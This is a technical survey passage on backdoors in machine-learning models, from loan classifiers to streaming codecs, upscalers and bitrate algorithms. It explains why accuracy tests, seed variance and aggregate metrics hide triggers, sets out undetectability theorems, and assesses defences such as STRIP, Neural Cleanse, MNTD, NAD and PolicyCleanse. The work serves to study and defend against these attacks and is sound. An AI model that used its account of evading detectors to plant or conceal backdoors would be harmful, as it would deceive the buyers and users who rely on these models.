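In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the network on a sample of typical applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has added a backdoor that makes the network approve any application after a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell applicants the knowledge of how to make that change. A random sample of applications is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

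How unlikely depends on how rare the trigger is. Suppose a bitrate algorithm fails under a condition that arises in one of every 10,000 sessions. If a tester picks 10,000 sessions at random, the chance that none of them meets the condition is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The tester would need about 30,000 sessions to reduce that chance to 5%. Those sessions would contain three failures on average, which would lower the pass rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Somebody would have to examine the failures one by one to learn anything from them.

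A secret pattern is much harder to find. Suppose the trigger is 16 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and each value only has to fall in the correct half of its range. Random pixels would match all 48 values about once in 280 trillion tries. Real pictures are not random, but an attacker can choose a pattern that does not occur in them, so testing more ordinary pictures doesn't help.

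However, testers don't have to choose their tests at random, which is a serious objection when the trigger is an operating condition. A tester who runs 200 sessions on each of 40 kinds of connection will cover even a kind that accounts for only one in 10,000 live sessions. Random testing would probably be enough to include the clients targeted by MAFL, the attack on bitrate selection. It targeted one client in 20, and a random sample of 100 sessions would miss a group of that size only 0.6% of the time. The assumption that tests will miss the trigger is therefore nearly certain for a secret pixel pattern but weak for a cellular connection.

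An accuracy test can also miss a backdoor when the test data contains the trigger. Suppose a company gathers labelled clips from the web and sets some aside at random for testing. If an attacker has poisoned 5% of the collection, about 5% of the test clips will contain the trigger and carry the attacker's false labels. A backdoored network that gets 90% of the ordinary clips right and gives the attacker's label to 97% of the triggered ones would score 90.35%. The backdoor would raise the score slightly because the test would count its false answers as correct.

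### Clean performance stays within tolerance

The best-documented figures come from ATTEQ-NN, the attack on image classifiers that optimises a faint trigger. Gong and colleagues give the accuracy of a model without the backdoor for each dataset, so readers can calculate how much the backdoor reduced accuracy at their default settings.

| Dataset | Honest model | Backdoored model | Change in points | Test images | Extra errors |
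|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 92.43% | 92.40% | −0.03 | 3,925 | 1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.25% | 97.19% | −0.06 | 12,630 | 8 |
| Flowers, small pictures | 98.5% | 97.5% | −1.0 | 200 | 2 |
| Flowers, large pictures | 97.5% | 96.0% | −1.5 | 200 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.94% | 88.90% | −3.04 | 10,000 | 304 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.09% | 74.91% | −4.18 | 10,000 | 418 |

No buyer would notice the change in accuracy on ImageNette or the traffic signs. The flower results are weak evidence either way, because two or three pictures account for the whole difference. With a smaller share of poisoned data, the backdoored model for large flower pictures scored 98.5%, one percentage point above the clean model.

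The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are too large to be explained by chance. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose by more than a third, from 8.1% to 11.1%. Two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.4 points because of which pictures happened to be in the test set, and this 3-point difference is about seven times that. A buyer who had trained a model without a backdoor on the same data would notice the gap, but one whose contract required at least 85% accuracy would accept the model.

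Other attacks lower accuracy more, which is the main evidence against this premise. Gong and colleagues point out that Hidden Backdoor (HB), a rival attack they tested, lowered accuracy by up to 7.82 points on the traffic signs with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, and that a user might reject such a model. At that setting, HB succeeded on only 8% of triggered pictures, so the attacker would have damaged the model and gained almost nothing. The team's results also include larger losses than the one they mention. HB lowered accuracy by 9.15 points on the same dataset with 5% of the data poisoned, and BadNets, the white-square attack, lowered it by 21 points on ImageNette with 30% poisoned.

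An attacker who supplies the finished model can measure its clean accuracy before delivery and retrain it if the accuracy is too low. ATTEQ-NN trains on clean data alone in every other round, which raised clean accuracy from 86.1% to 90.9% with an opaque trigger on ImageNette, compared with 92.4% for a model without the backdoor. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control, because the victim trains the model and the attacker may never see the result.

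An accuracy loss too small to notice at delivery can also grow later. Companies often adapt a purchased model to a new task by keeping its early layers and retraining the rest. When Gong and colleagues adapted a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to CIFAR-100, it scored 87.5%, compared with 88.1% for a model adapted from a clean one. The backdoored model trained on the small flower pictures had originally lost only about a point of accuracy, but after adaptation it scored 83.8%, compared with 91.4% for the clean version.

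Results are also mixed for codecs and upscalers. Few buyers would question the codec with four triggers, which lost a little quality but produced smaller files, but a careful buyer would question the backdoored versions of the upscaler TTSR. The premise that backdoors preserve quality therefore fits successful attacks better than attacks in general.

### Honestly trained networks differ by as much

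Two models without backdoors will not have the same score, even if they are trained in the same way. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A buyer who rejects any model that scores even slightly below one without a backdoor could therefore reject other models that have no backdoor.

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained thousands of networks that differed only in their seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) did the same on a larger scale.

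| Experiment | Models | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 points | 1.82 points |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 points | 1.27 points |
| Picard, ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 points | 0.44 points |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, longest training | 60,000 | 94.42% | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

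The ImageNet models all started from the same pretrained network, so models trained from scratch would probably vary more.

ATTEQ-NN's accuracy losses on ImageNette and the traffic signs are smaller than any standard deviation in the table, so a buyer could not distinguish them from the effect of the random seed. But its loss on CIFAR-10, 3.04 points, is larger than the gap between the best and worst of Picard's 10,000 seeds. The comparison is rough because the networks were of different types, but an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain a loss that large.

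Jordan argues that most of the variation in networks' scores reflects luck with the particular pictures in the test, not differences in quality. He split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 pictures and compared each network's scores on them. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

His estimate is that the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, is about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the typical true difference is about

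$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.03 \text{ points}$$

A larger test set would therefore make these backdoors much easier to detect. With a million test pictures instead of 10,000, luck would contribute about 0.015 points, and the total standard deviation would be under 0.04 points. A backdoor that lowered accuracy by 0.2 points would then stand out clearly. But the buyer would need a million labelled pictures and several models without backdoors, all trained in exactly the same way, and a company with those resources could probably have trained the network itself.

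Jordan also found exceptions. When the test data come from a different source than the training data, honestly trained networks differ in true quality, and a larger test set does not remove the difference. This is often the case in streaming, where a service may train a network on old clips or recorded connections and use it on new ones. The premise may therefore hold better for streaming than for CIFAR-10.

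Models that nobody has tampered with can also differ widely in ways that accuracy does not measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often software could prove that no small change to an input would alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, this certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst models. A buyer therefore could not infer tampering from one model's poor robustness.

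### Averages hide harm to a small group

MAFL is the clearest example. In the simulation with a cellular target and broadband for everyone else, counting the attacker's own player as an ordinary client gives 19 ordinary clients and one target. Using the scores that Zhang and Huang report, the average before the attack was

$$\frac{19 \times 22.06 + (-0.22)}{20} = 20.95$$

and the average afterwards was

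$$\frac{19 \times 21.80 + (-4.59)}{20} = 20.48$$

The average across clients falls by 2.2%, although the target's playback has become almost unwatchable. The target accounts for slightly less than half of that fall. If the target were one of 1,000 clients, its loss would lower the average by only 0.004 points.

How easily a company could detect these changes depends on how much session scores vary. A common rule of thumb gives the number of sessions needed in each of two groups, one using the honest algorithm and one using the suspect algorithm:

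$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the difference to detect. With this many sessions, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang and Huang do not give a standard deviation, so the following figures use an illustrative value of 10.

| What the company compares | Fall in score | Sessions needed per group |
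|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clients only | 0.26 | 23,700 |
| All clients together | 0.47 | 7,400 |
| Clients with the target's kind of connection | 4.37 | 84 |

If σ were 20 instead of 10, all three numbers would be four times as large, but their ratios would be the same.

The table also supports the best objection to the premise, that companies don't have to rely on one average. If one session in 20 is cellular, a company would need about 1,700 sessions with each algorithm to collect 84 cellular ones. That is fewer than a quarter of the sessions it would need to detect the attack in the overall average. Reporting results separately for each connection type takes little effort and would expose this version of MAFL.

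Splitting the data into groups can also produce false alarms. A company that compared 50 groups at the 5% level would expect two or three even if the algorithm had no backdoor. It could allow for this with a stricter threshold, but detecting a fall of 4.37 points would then take about 180 sessions in the affected group instead of 84. Choosing the groups is harder. A backdoor aimed at cellular viewers in moving cars would be much less visible in a group that contained every cellular viewer, and the number of possible groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined.

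The choice of score matters as much as the choice of groups. In the same simulation, average rebuffering across all 20 clients rises 35%, from 1.89 to 2.56 seconds per minute. A company that tracked rebuffering separately would see a much larger change than one that tracked only the combined score.

### Noise in real streaming measurements

Real viewing data are noisier than a simulation. For *Learning in situ* (2019), Yan, Ayers and colleagues ran Puffer, a public website that streamed live television and randomly assigned each viewing session to a bitrate algorithm. Viewers did not know which algorithm they had. Over about eight months, Puffer streamed 14.2 years of video to roughly 56,000 people.

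Stalls were rare and unevenly spread. In the main comparison of five algorithms, only 3% of 458,801 streams had any stall, so a few bad sessions could change an algorithm's result considerably. With 1.75 years of video for each algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for the share of time spent stalled was still between ±10% and ±17% of its value. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of video per algorithm would not be enough to detect a 20% improvement in that share.

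MAFL increased rebuffering for the broadband clients by 19%. Going by Puffer's figures, a service could collect a year of video with each algorithm and still not be sure of the change. This comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because frequent stalls are easier to measure than rare ones, and the simulated clients stalled for about 3% of their viewing time, compared with 0.1% to 0.25% for Puffer's viewers. The sixfold increase for the target would be far easier to detect, provided somebody examined that target's kind of connection.

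Large companies have more data, but they also look for smaller effects. Yan and colleagues note that even Facebook's large test of a learned bitrate algorithm found no change in rebuffering beyond statistical noise. On Puffer, they compared versions of their own algorithm last trained in February, March, April and May with one retrained every day. After more than 100 days of video for each, they found no significant difference. An operator with that much data could miss a modest change in a model's behaviour, whether an attacker or a routine update had caused it.

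Puffer's data also support splitting up the results. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 16% of viewing time but 82% of stalls. A service that reported stalls separately for slow connections would be measuring the group where most stalls happen, which also includes the viewers whom an attack like MAFL could harm most easily.

A simulator avoids much of this noise because it can run two algorithms on the same recorded connections, so any difference in their results comes from the algorithms and not from luck in who watched what. In principle, this would make even a loss of 0.26 points easy to measure. But the recordings may leave out conditions that occur in real use, including the backdoor's trigger. Yan and colleagues trained one version of their algorithm entirely in an emulated network, and it performed far worse than every other algorithm when real viewers used it.

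### What a natural-looking trigger adds

Besides accuracy scores, a company has some protection because people sometimes inspect the data. They may look through training pictures before using them, or examine an input after the network makes a serious mistake.

Suppose a face recognition system admits several strangers and a security team checks their photographs. If every photograph has a white square in the corner, the team will soon suspect a connection. If the trigger is as faint as ATTEQ-NN's, the photographs look ordinary, and the team may attribute the errors to the network's normal failure rate. Even without a backdoor, Gong and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier gets about 28 in every 1,000 signs wrong, so a few more errors would not seem strange.

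Inspecting the buyer's own test images would not reveal either trigger, because those images contain neither. A trigger's natural appearance matters only where people see poisoned training data or triggered inputs.

Viewer complaints are another check on streaming systems. A convincing triggered output, such as a sharp picture with the wrong sponsor's name, would prompt few complaints. If a backdoor caused stalls instead, viewers might blame their internet provider.

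Human review may never have provided much protection. A service that receives millions of uploads can have people check only a tiny share of them, so an obvious trigger might be nearly as safe for the attacker as a faint one. The trigger's appearance matters more when the dataset is small and carefully reviewed, or after an incident has given someone a reason to look.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

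The argument so far is about one kind of check. Cryptographers have asked whether any check could do better. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

$$\left| \Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = \text{accept}] - \Pr[D(h) = \text{accept}] \right|$$

is negligible. Here h is a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ is one from the attacker's. "Efficient" means that the test's running time does not explode as the model grows, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely fast.

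If a model without a backdoor would pass an accuracy check 99% of the time, an undetectably backdoored model must also pass it practically 99% of the time. It follows from the definition of undetectability that the trigger rarely appears in ordinary data and that the backdoored model is not noticeably less accurate. Otherwise, the two models would be easy to tell apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier and keep it undetectable to a tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagreed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible, so running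 more of these tests should not help. The theorem does not cover a tester who examines the weights.

The results are narrower when testers can see everything, including the weights and the training data. They apply to a method called random Fourier features and to networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or find a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph. Neither assumption has been proven, although lattice problems also underlie modern encryption standards.

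*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that reduces n input values to m values, where m is smaller than n. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

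The backdoor is a secret list z of +1s and −1s that the first layer almost cancels out. In a toy version with four inputs and one output, the first layer multiplies the inputs by 0.8, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2 and adds the results. The inputs 120, 80, 60 and 200 give 170. Adding z = (1, −1, 1, −1) changes them to 121, 79, 61 and 199, which also give 170. Anyone could find this z by trying all 16 combinations of signs. With thousands of inputs and suitable settings, finding a list that cancels nearly as well is infeasible under the lattice assumption, but the attacker knows z because they chose it before generating the table of weights.

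The theorem limits the advantage of every possible test, including one with unlimited computing power, to roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the honest model is 99% accurate, the backdoored model is at least 99% − ε accurate.

This guarantee is strong only when the first layer discards nearly all of its input. If the layer reduces 10,000 values to 100, ε is about 0.1, so the theorem allows accuracy to fall by up to ten points, though the actual loss could be much smaller. Bringing ε down to 0.01 would require a ten-thousandfold reduction. The 6.2 million colour values in a high-definition frame would become about 620 numbers, which might be enough to label a scene but not to reconstruct it. Engineers also normally train the first layer of learned codecs and upscalers, and the theorem does not apply when that layer is trained.

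The backdoor is also unusual in making different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas most attacks on classifiers make a triggered input produce a false label. On an ordinary picture with 256 levels per colour, adding z changes each value by one step, and a good network should give similar outputs for the original and changed pictures anyway. The backdoor would matter more for inputs with only a few possible values, where one step is a large change.

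Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier work. An undetectable backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it lets them do something others cannot. In the random Fourier features version, someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the attacker's. Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor gives its owner an advantage that grows exponentially with n/m.

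*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for pretrained image classifiers, but only relative to a version of the model with added noise. Clean accuracy fell 1.5 to 8.5 points below that of the original model.

These theorems are about detection, and a company may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) proves that this is possible in some cases, using only the model's inputs and outputs. One method removes every backdoor from a model if the correct labels nearly follow a particular kind of mathematical function. A more efficient method protects individual inputs with high probability. The condition on the labels is demanding, and there is no obvious reason the labels of real video would meet it.

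## Checks that can reveal them

Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor, so researchers have developed checks that look for one directly. Some examine each input, and others examine the model. There are also methods that try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. A company can also monitor how a network behaves after deploying it.

Most of these checks come from work on classifiers, where the attacker usually wants one particular label, the target class. Codecs and upscalers output pictures, so they have no target class. A bitrate algorithm does choose from a short list, but no bitrate is wrong in itself, since 1 Mbps is a good choice on a slow connection and a poor one on a fast connection. Whether a check is useful in streaming therefore depends on what it assumes.

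### Looking for triggers in the inputs

STRIP screens inputs while a classifier is in use. It copies an input many times, blends each copy with a different picture, and records the classifier's answers. A photograph of a dog blended with lorries, ships and horses should produce varied and uncertain answers. If the photograph carries a strong trigger, the classifier should keep giving the attacker's label. STRIP measures the uncertainty with entropy:

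$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to label k. With ten equally likely labels, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If one label has 97% and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.29 bits. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

STRIP relies on the trigger overpowering the rest of the picture. This did not hold for ATTEQ-NN, the attack on image classifiers with a faint, optimised trigger. Gong and colleagues found that its triggered pictures had similar entropy to clean ones on all six of their datasets. For three older attacks, STRIP clearly separated triggered pictures from clean ones on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, but not on the flower photographs or ImageNette, where those attacks often failed anyway.

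STRIP needs label probabilities, which a codec doesn't produce, so it can't run on one unchanged. An engineer could blend a frame with others and check whether the compressed file stays unusually large, but the blending would weaken a faint trigger. Yu and colleagues add that STRIP relies on the trigger being the same in every picture, whereas theirs adapts to each one. They conclude that their codec backdoor would escape STRIP, but they did not test this.

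A similar check seems more promising for an upscaler whose backdoor always produces the same false picture, because blended inputs should otherwise give different outputs. It would work badly for a bitrate algorithm. Even without a backdoor, the algorithm picks the highest bitrate almost every time on a fast connection, so its choices would have low entropy.

### Cleaning the inputs

A company can also process every input to try to destroy any trigger, without checking which inputs contain one. This method doesn't require a target class, but it works only if the trigger is more fragile than the picture. Yu and colleagues tested it on a learned codec with a backdoor that ruins the decoded picture. They either blurred each picture before encoding, with a blur width σ measured in pixels, or reduced the number of levels per colour.

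| Processing before encoding | PSNR, triggered pictures | PSNR, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 dB | 30.97 dB |
| Blur, σ = 0.3 | 3.46 dB | 30.93 dB |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 10.34 dB | 29.62 dB |
| Blur, σ = 0.6 | 20.76 dB | 28.77 dB |
| 16 levels per colour | 5.65 dB | 27.37 dB |
| 8 levels per colour | 12.86 dB | 22.08 dB |

The widest blur helped most, but it lowered the quality of every ordinary picture by 2.2 dB. Few streaming services would accept that loss on all their video to guard against a trigger that may never appear. Triggered pictures were still poor after the blur, at 20.76 dB, which means a typical error of about 23 steps out of 255. Reducing the colour levels damaged ordinary pictures more and repaired triggered ones less.

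Blurring worked much better against LIRA, an older attack that Yu and colleagues adapted to the same codec. At σ = 0.5, blurring raised the quality of the triggered pictures from 6.31 to 29.38 dB, almost matching that of ordinary pictures blurred in the same way.

Yu and colleagues also found that tripling the trigger's strength overcame the blur, bringing the decoded picture back down to 4.08 dB. But the stronger trigger typically changed a pixel by nearly four steps instead of a little over one, and the similarity to the original fell from about 46 to 36.5 dB. Most participants in Redgrave and Czajka's viewing study noticed noise limited to four steps, so even an imperfect filter can force an attacker to use a trigger that people are more likely to see.

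This defence works less well against the group's later attack, which was designed to survive processing. On one codec, after JPEG compression at quality 50, the original bit-rate attack reached only 0.80 bits per pixel (bpp), but the later version still reached 2.53 bpp.

Processing images may be more useful for detecting a backdoor than for countering it. Light JPEG compression brought another codec's bit rate for triggered images nearly back to normal. An ordinary picture should need about the same number of bits with or without this step, so a service could compress a sample of frames both ways and investigate large differences. This check is inferred from the attack's results, and the group did not test it as a defence. The later attack would produce a smaller difference.

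Guo and colleagues, who developed the BadSR attack on upscalers, tried cleaning the low-resolution images in the poisoned training set before training on them. When they reduced the number of colour levels, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on all five upscalers. JPEG compression lowered the success rate gradually, except on ESRGAN, where it fell sharply. They wrote in 2025 that there was little research on defences for upscalers.

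Cleaning the inputs does not suit MAFL, the attack on bitrate selection, because its trigger is an accurate measurement of the viewer's connection.

### Examining the model

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a classifier before anyone uses it. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that would make pictures of other things receive that label. A backdoor should act as a shortcut, so the attacker's label should need a much smaller change than the rest. An anomaly index measures how far a label's result m is from the others:

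$$\text{index} = \frac{|m - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the results from their median. Suppose a classifier has ten labels. Nine need changes to 57, 58, and so on up to 65 pixels, while the tenth needs changes to only 12. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the tenth label has an index of about 13, far above the usual threshold of 2.

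ATTEQ-NN's target label stayed below the threshold on all six datasets, with an index between 0.09 and 1.76. BadNets, TrojanNN and Hidden Backdoor (HB) all scored above 2.3 wherever their attacks worked.

The method needs a list of possible targets to search. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that this fails for regression models because their outputs are continuous, so the attacker could have chosen any of infinitely many values. The paper presents DRMGuard as the first detector of backdoors in regression models that take images as input. DRMGuard searches for a trigger using patterns in the model's outputs and internal features, and it detected various attacks across two tasks and four datasets.

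A no-reference quality model is also a regression model, so DRMGuard might work on it. The known attack on such models could still be hard to detect, because it shifts each score by a chosen amount instead of forcing one fixed value. A codec differs more from the models in the DRMGuard study, since it outputs a whole picture.

Searching for the largest error requires no target. Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) did this in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* for a network that prices financial derivatives. They looked for inputs where the network's error was greater than at neighbouring inputs, using a slow but trusted pricing method, or "oracle", to supply the correct values. They treated an error peak close to many training examples as suspicious.

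A codec's output is easy to check because the correct output is the original picture. A tester could start from ordinary frames and search for small changes that greatly increase the file size or the error. Such changes also exist for codecs without backdoors, but Chang and colleagues' adversarial examples did little more than double the bit rate, while Yu and colleagues' backdoor raised it 33-fold. An increase of ten times or more would therefore deserve investigation. The search could still miss a trigger that works only in a very precise form, and neither group tried it as a defence.

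A bitrate algorithm has few possible outputs for Neural Cleanse to search, but the method treats an easy change of output as a sign of tampering. That doesn't hold here, because a small fall in connection speed should sometimes change the choice from 3 Mbps to 1.5 Mbps.

A meta-classifier such as MNTD is trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, so it relies on fewer assumptions about the network's output. MNTD detected all four rival attacks, but ATTEQ-NN's models evaded it "in some cases". Gong and colleagues do not say how many, so MNTD may still have caught a substantial share of those models.

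MNTD's accuracy on standard attacks ranged from 83% to 94%, depending on the dataset and attack. If it were 90% accurate on both clean and backdoored models, a company that screened 98 clean models and two backdoored ones would probably catch both backdoored models, but it would also flag about ten clean ones. The company would need a second test to tell them apart.

The method could in principle work for codecs, upscalers and bitrate algorithms, provided its training examples include backdoors similar to the attacker's. The main obstacle is the amount of training required. Gong and colleagues trained 4,096 models for each dataset. If one codec took a day to train, training that many would take 11 years on one machine or 41 days on 100. Bitrate networks are much smaller, so it would be more practical to start with them.

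### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

In pruning, the defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, assuming that these include the ones the backdoor uses, and stops when clean accuracy falls to a chosen limit. Gong and colleagues report that with a limit of 80%, the ATTEQ-NN attack still succeeded more than 82% of the time on every dataset. The limit is probably 80% of the original accuracy, because their backdoored CIFAR-100 model was less than 75% accurate before pruning.

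Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. When Gong and colleagues retrained every layer on a tenth of the clean training data, the rival attacks stopped working. They report that ATTEQ-NN kept a success rate above 92.5%. That figure cannot hold for all their default models, because the attack succeeded only 83% of the time on the large flower photographs before fine-tuning.

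In neural attention distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then trains the original to give weight to the same features. The table gives attack success rates before and after NAD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.9% → 10.1% | 98.1% → 13.1% | 35.1% → 4.6% |
| TrojanNN | 97.9% → 23.1% | 98.1% → 7.3% | 37.8% → 1.0% |
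| HB | 60.1% → 15.3% | 77.7% → 2.3% | 18.8% → 9.6% |
| RobNet | 95.6% → 10.8% | 99.5% → 5.4% | 82.0% → 7.1% |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.8% → 99.2% | 99.8% → 90.1% | 92.2% → 90.6% |

RobNet's results are a good reason to use several defences. It withstood pruning, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, but NAD largely removed it and MNTD detected it. ATTEQ-NN was the only attack of the five to survive NAD, and only MNTD showed any sign of detecting it. Gong and colleagues designed ATTEQ-NN and chose the tests, so a defender who adapted these methods to the attack might do better.

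None of the three repairs needs a target class, so all of them could be applied to a codec. Yu and colleagues tried two of them. They fine-tuned the backdoored encoder for 100 rounds on 5,000 clean photographs, and the attack weakened slightly at first but remained effective. The fine-tuning was fairly mild, because each training step was about a tenth as large as at the start of the original training. Larger steps or more data might remove the backdoor.

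Pruning 20% of the channels in the encoder's last layer reduced the PSNR of ordinary pictures to below 20 dB and did not stop the attack. Losing detail matters more in a codec than in a classifier because a codec has to reproduce the picture. NAD would also have trouble with this codec, because NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the codec and fine-tuning had not removed the backdoor.

### Testing learned policies

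To check a learned policy, such as a bitrate algorithm, a tester can measure the reward it receives for its choices instead of looking for a target class. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this reward to find backdoors in simulated two-player games. The attacker had trained one player to fail after its opponent made a secret sequence of moves.

PolicyCleanse trains a new opponent that earns more when the suspect player earns less. The opponent makes 10 or 40 moves, depending on the game, and then stands still for 50 steps. A player without a backdoor should do well against a motionless opponent, so an unusually low reward during those 50 steps suggests that the earlier moves activated a backdoor. The method therefore assumes that the trigger causes a noticeable and lasting fall in reward.

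The researchers tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean players for each type of player and game. The search found every backdoor when run from at least three random starting conditions, and it found no trigger in the clean players. With only one starting condition, it detected about 80% of the backdoors in three of the games.

Elsewhere, the paper reports a much lower chance of success per starting condition, at least 11.6% in the hardest game. At that rate, three independent attempts would have only a 31% chance of finding a backdoor, and a 99% chance would take 38 attempts. The lower figure may come from weaker versions of the attack, but a cautious tester would plan for dozens of runs. One full run took about six hours on a 2018 graphics card.

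After finding a trigger, Guo and colleagues replaced the player's bad moves with better ones and retrained the player on a mix of corrected and ordinary games. Its winning rate was at least 3% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their method, PolicyCleanse, is sensitive to attacks designed against it, but argue that these are less effective and easier to notice.

In bitrate selection, the network takes the place of the opponent. A search for low scores alone would find outages instead of backdoors, so it should look for connection speeds c that widen the gap between a trusted algorithm and the suspect one:

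$$\max_{c} \; \big[ R_{\text{trusted}}(c) - R_{\text{suspect}}(c) \big]$$

In the earlier example of badly timed choices, both sequences average 1.5 Mbps, but the one that starts with the higher bitrates stalls for 8 seconds and the other never stalls. Suppose the suspect algorithm makes the bad choices and the trusted one makes the good choices. Their total bitrates and total quality changes are the same, so their scores differ only by the stalling penalty, which is 34.4 points at 4.3 points per second. During a complete outage, both algorithms would stall and the gap between their scores would be close to zero.

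A large gap would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks also fail on unfamiliar connections, but the company would want to fix the problem either way. PolicyCleanse's results come from games, and nobody appears to have tried this version on a bitrate algorithm.

Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. Vyas and colleagues tested two of these, BIRD and SHINE, against TrojDRL, an older attack, and InfrectroRL, their own attack on a finished model's weights. The table gives average game scores after each defence.

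| Game | Defence | TrojDRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 263.5 |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both defences almost completely repaired the player attacked by TrojDRL but did not help the one attacked by InfrectroRL. In Space Invaders, where a player that hasn't been attacked scores about 600, they may have helped a little. A defence that works against attacks during training may therefore fail when someone alters the model after training.

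Two papers from 2026 present methods that avoid retraining. *Plan2Cleanse* simulates possible futures to find sequences of events that make a policy perform badly, then uses the same kind of planning after deployment to steer the policy away from harm. *BehaviorGuard* monitors a policy's behaviour for drift and needs neither rewards nor knowledge of the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* criticises PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE for relying on unusual rewards and resource-intensive retraining.

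A player could apply the planning idea by blocking requests for any piece whose predicted download time is longer than the video left in its buffer. In the 8-second example, this rule would block the first request for 2 Mbps, because that piece would take 8 seconds to arrive and the buffer holds only 4. The rule would limit the harm even if nobody knew about the backdoor. But it depends on a good forecast of connection speed, and it would still need to allow the lowest bitrate when every option is too slow.

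Drift detection looks less suitable for MAFL. A target who always watches over a cellular connection never sees the poisoned model behave well, so there is no good behaviour to compare with.

### Checks for a streaming service

A streaming company has information that a classifier's owner usually lacks, including the size of every file, the original video and playback reports from millions of players. It can use this information to notice or limit harm without identifying a trigger. This is useful because theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out some kinds of detection. Support for these checks comes partly from measurements in attack experiments and partly from reasoning.

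| Check | What researchers have measured | What is only reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on bits per frame | A trigger raised a codec's rate from 0.26 to 9.05 bpp | A limit would stop this with few false alarms |
| Comparison with the original or a trusted codec | A trigger reduced decoded pictures to about 5 dB | A service could afford to check enough of its video |
| QoE by network type and device | In a simulation, the target's rebuffering rose about sixfold | The difference would stand out among real viewers |
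| Control over models and updates | Fine-tuning left a codec's backdoor working | Better records and signatures would have kept the model out |

**Limits on bits per frame.** The limit for each frame should be relative to the size of the same frame from a conventional codec. A fixed limit would be awkward because a shot of falling confetti needs far more data than a title card. If the conventional codec needs 20 kB and the service allows up to three times as much, the 445 kB file that the bit-rate attack produced would exceed the 60 kB limit, and the service would send the conventional version. An attacker who stayed below the limit could at most triple the size of the frame. The service should also limit the total for each piece of video, since many frames just under the limit could still cause a stall.

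**Comparison with a trusted result.** The service could decode a sample of its own files with a trusted decoder and compare the results with the originals. If the trigger that ruins the picture were present, the fall from about 31 to 5 dB would be obvious. File sizes would not reveal this trigger, because it makes the file slightly smaller.

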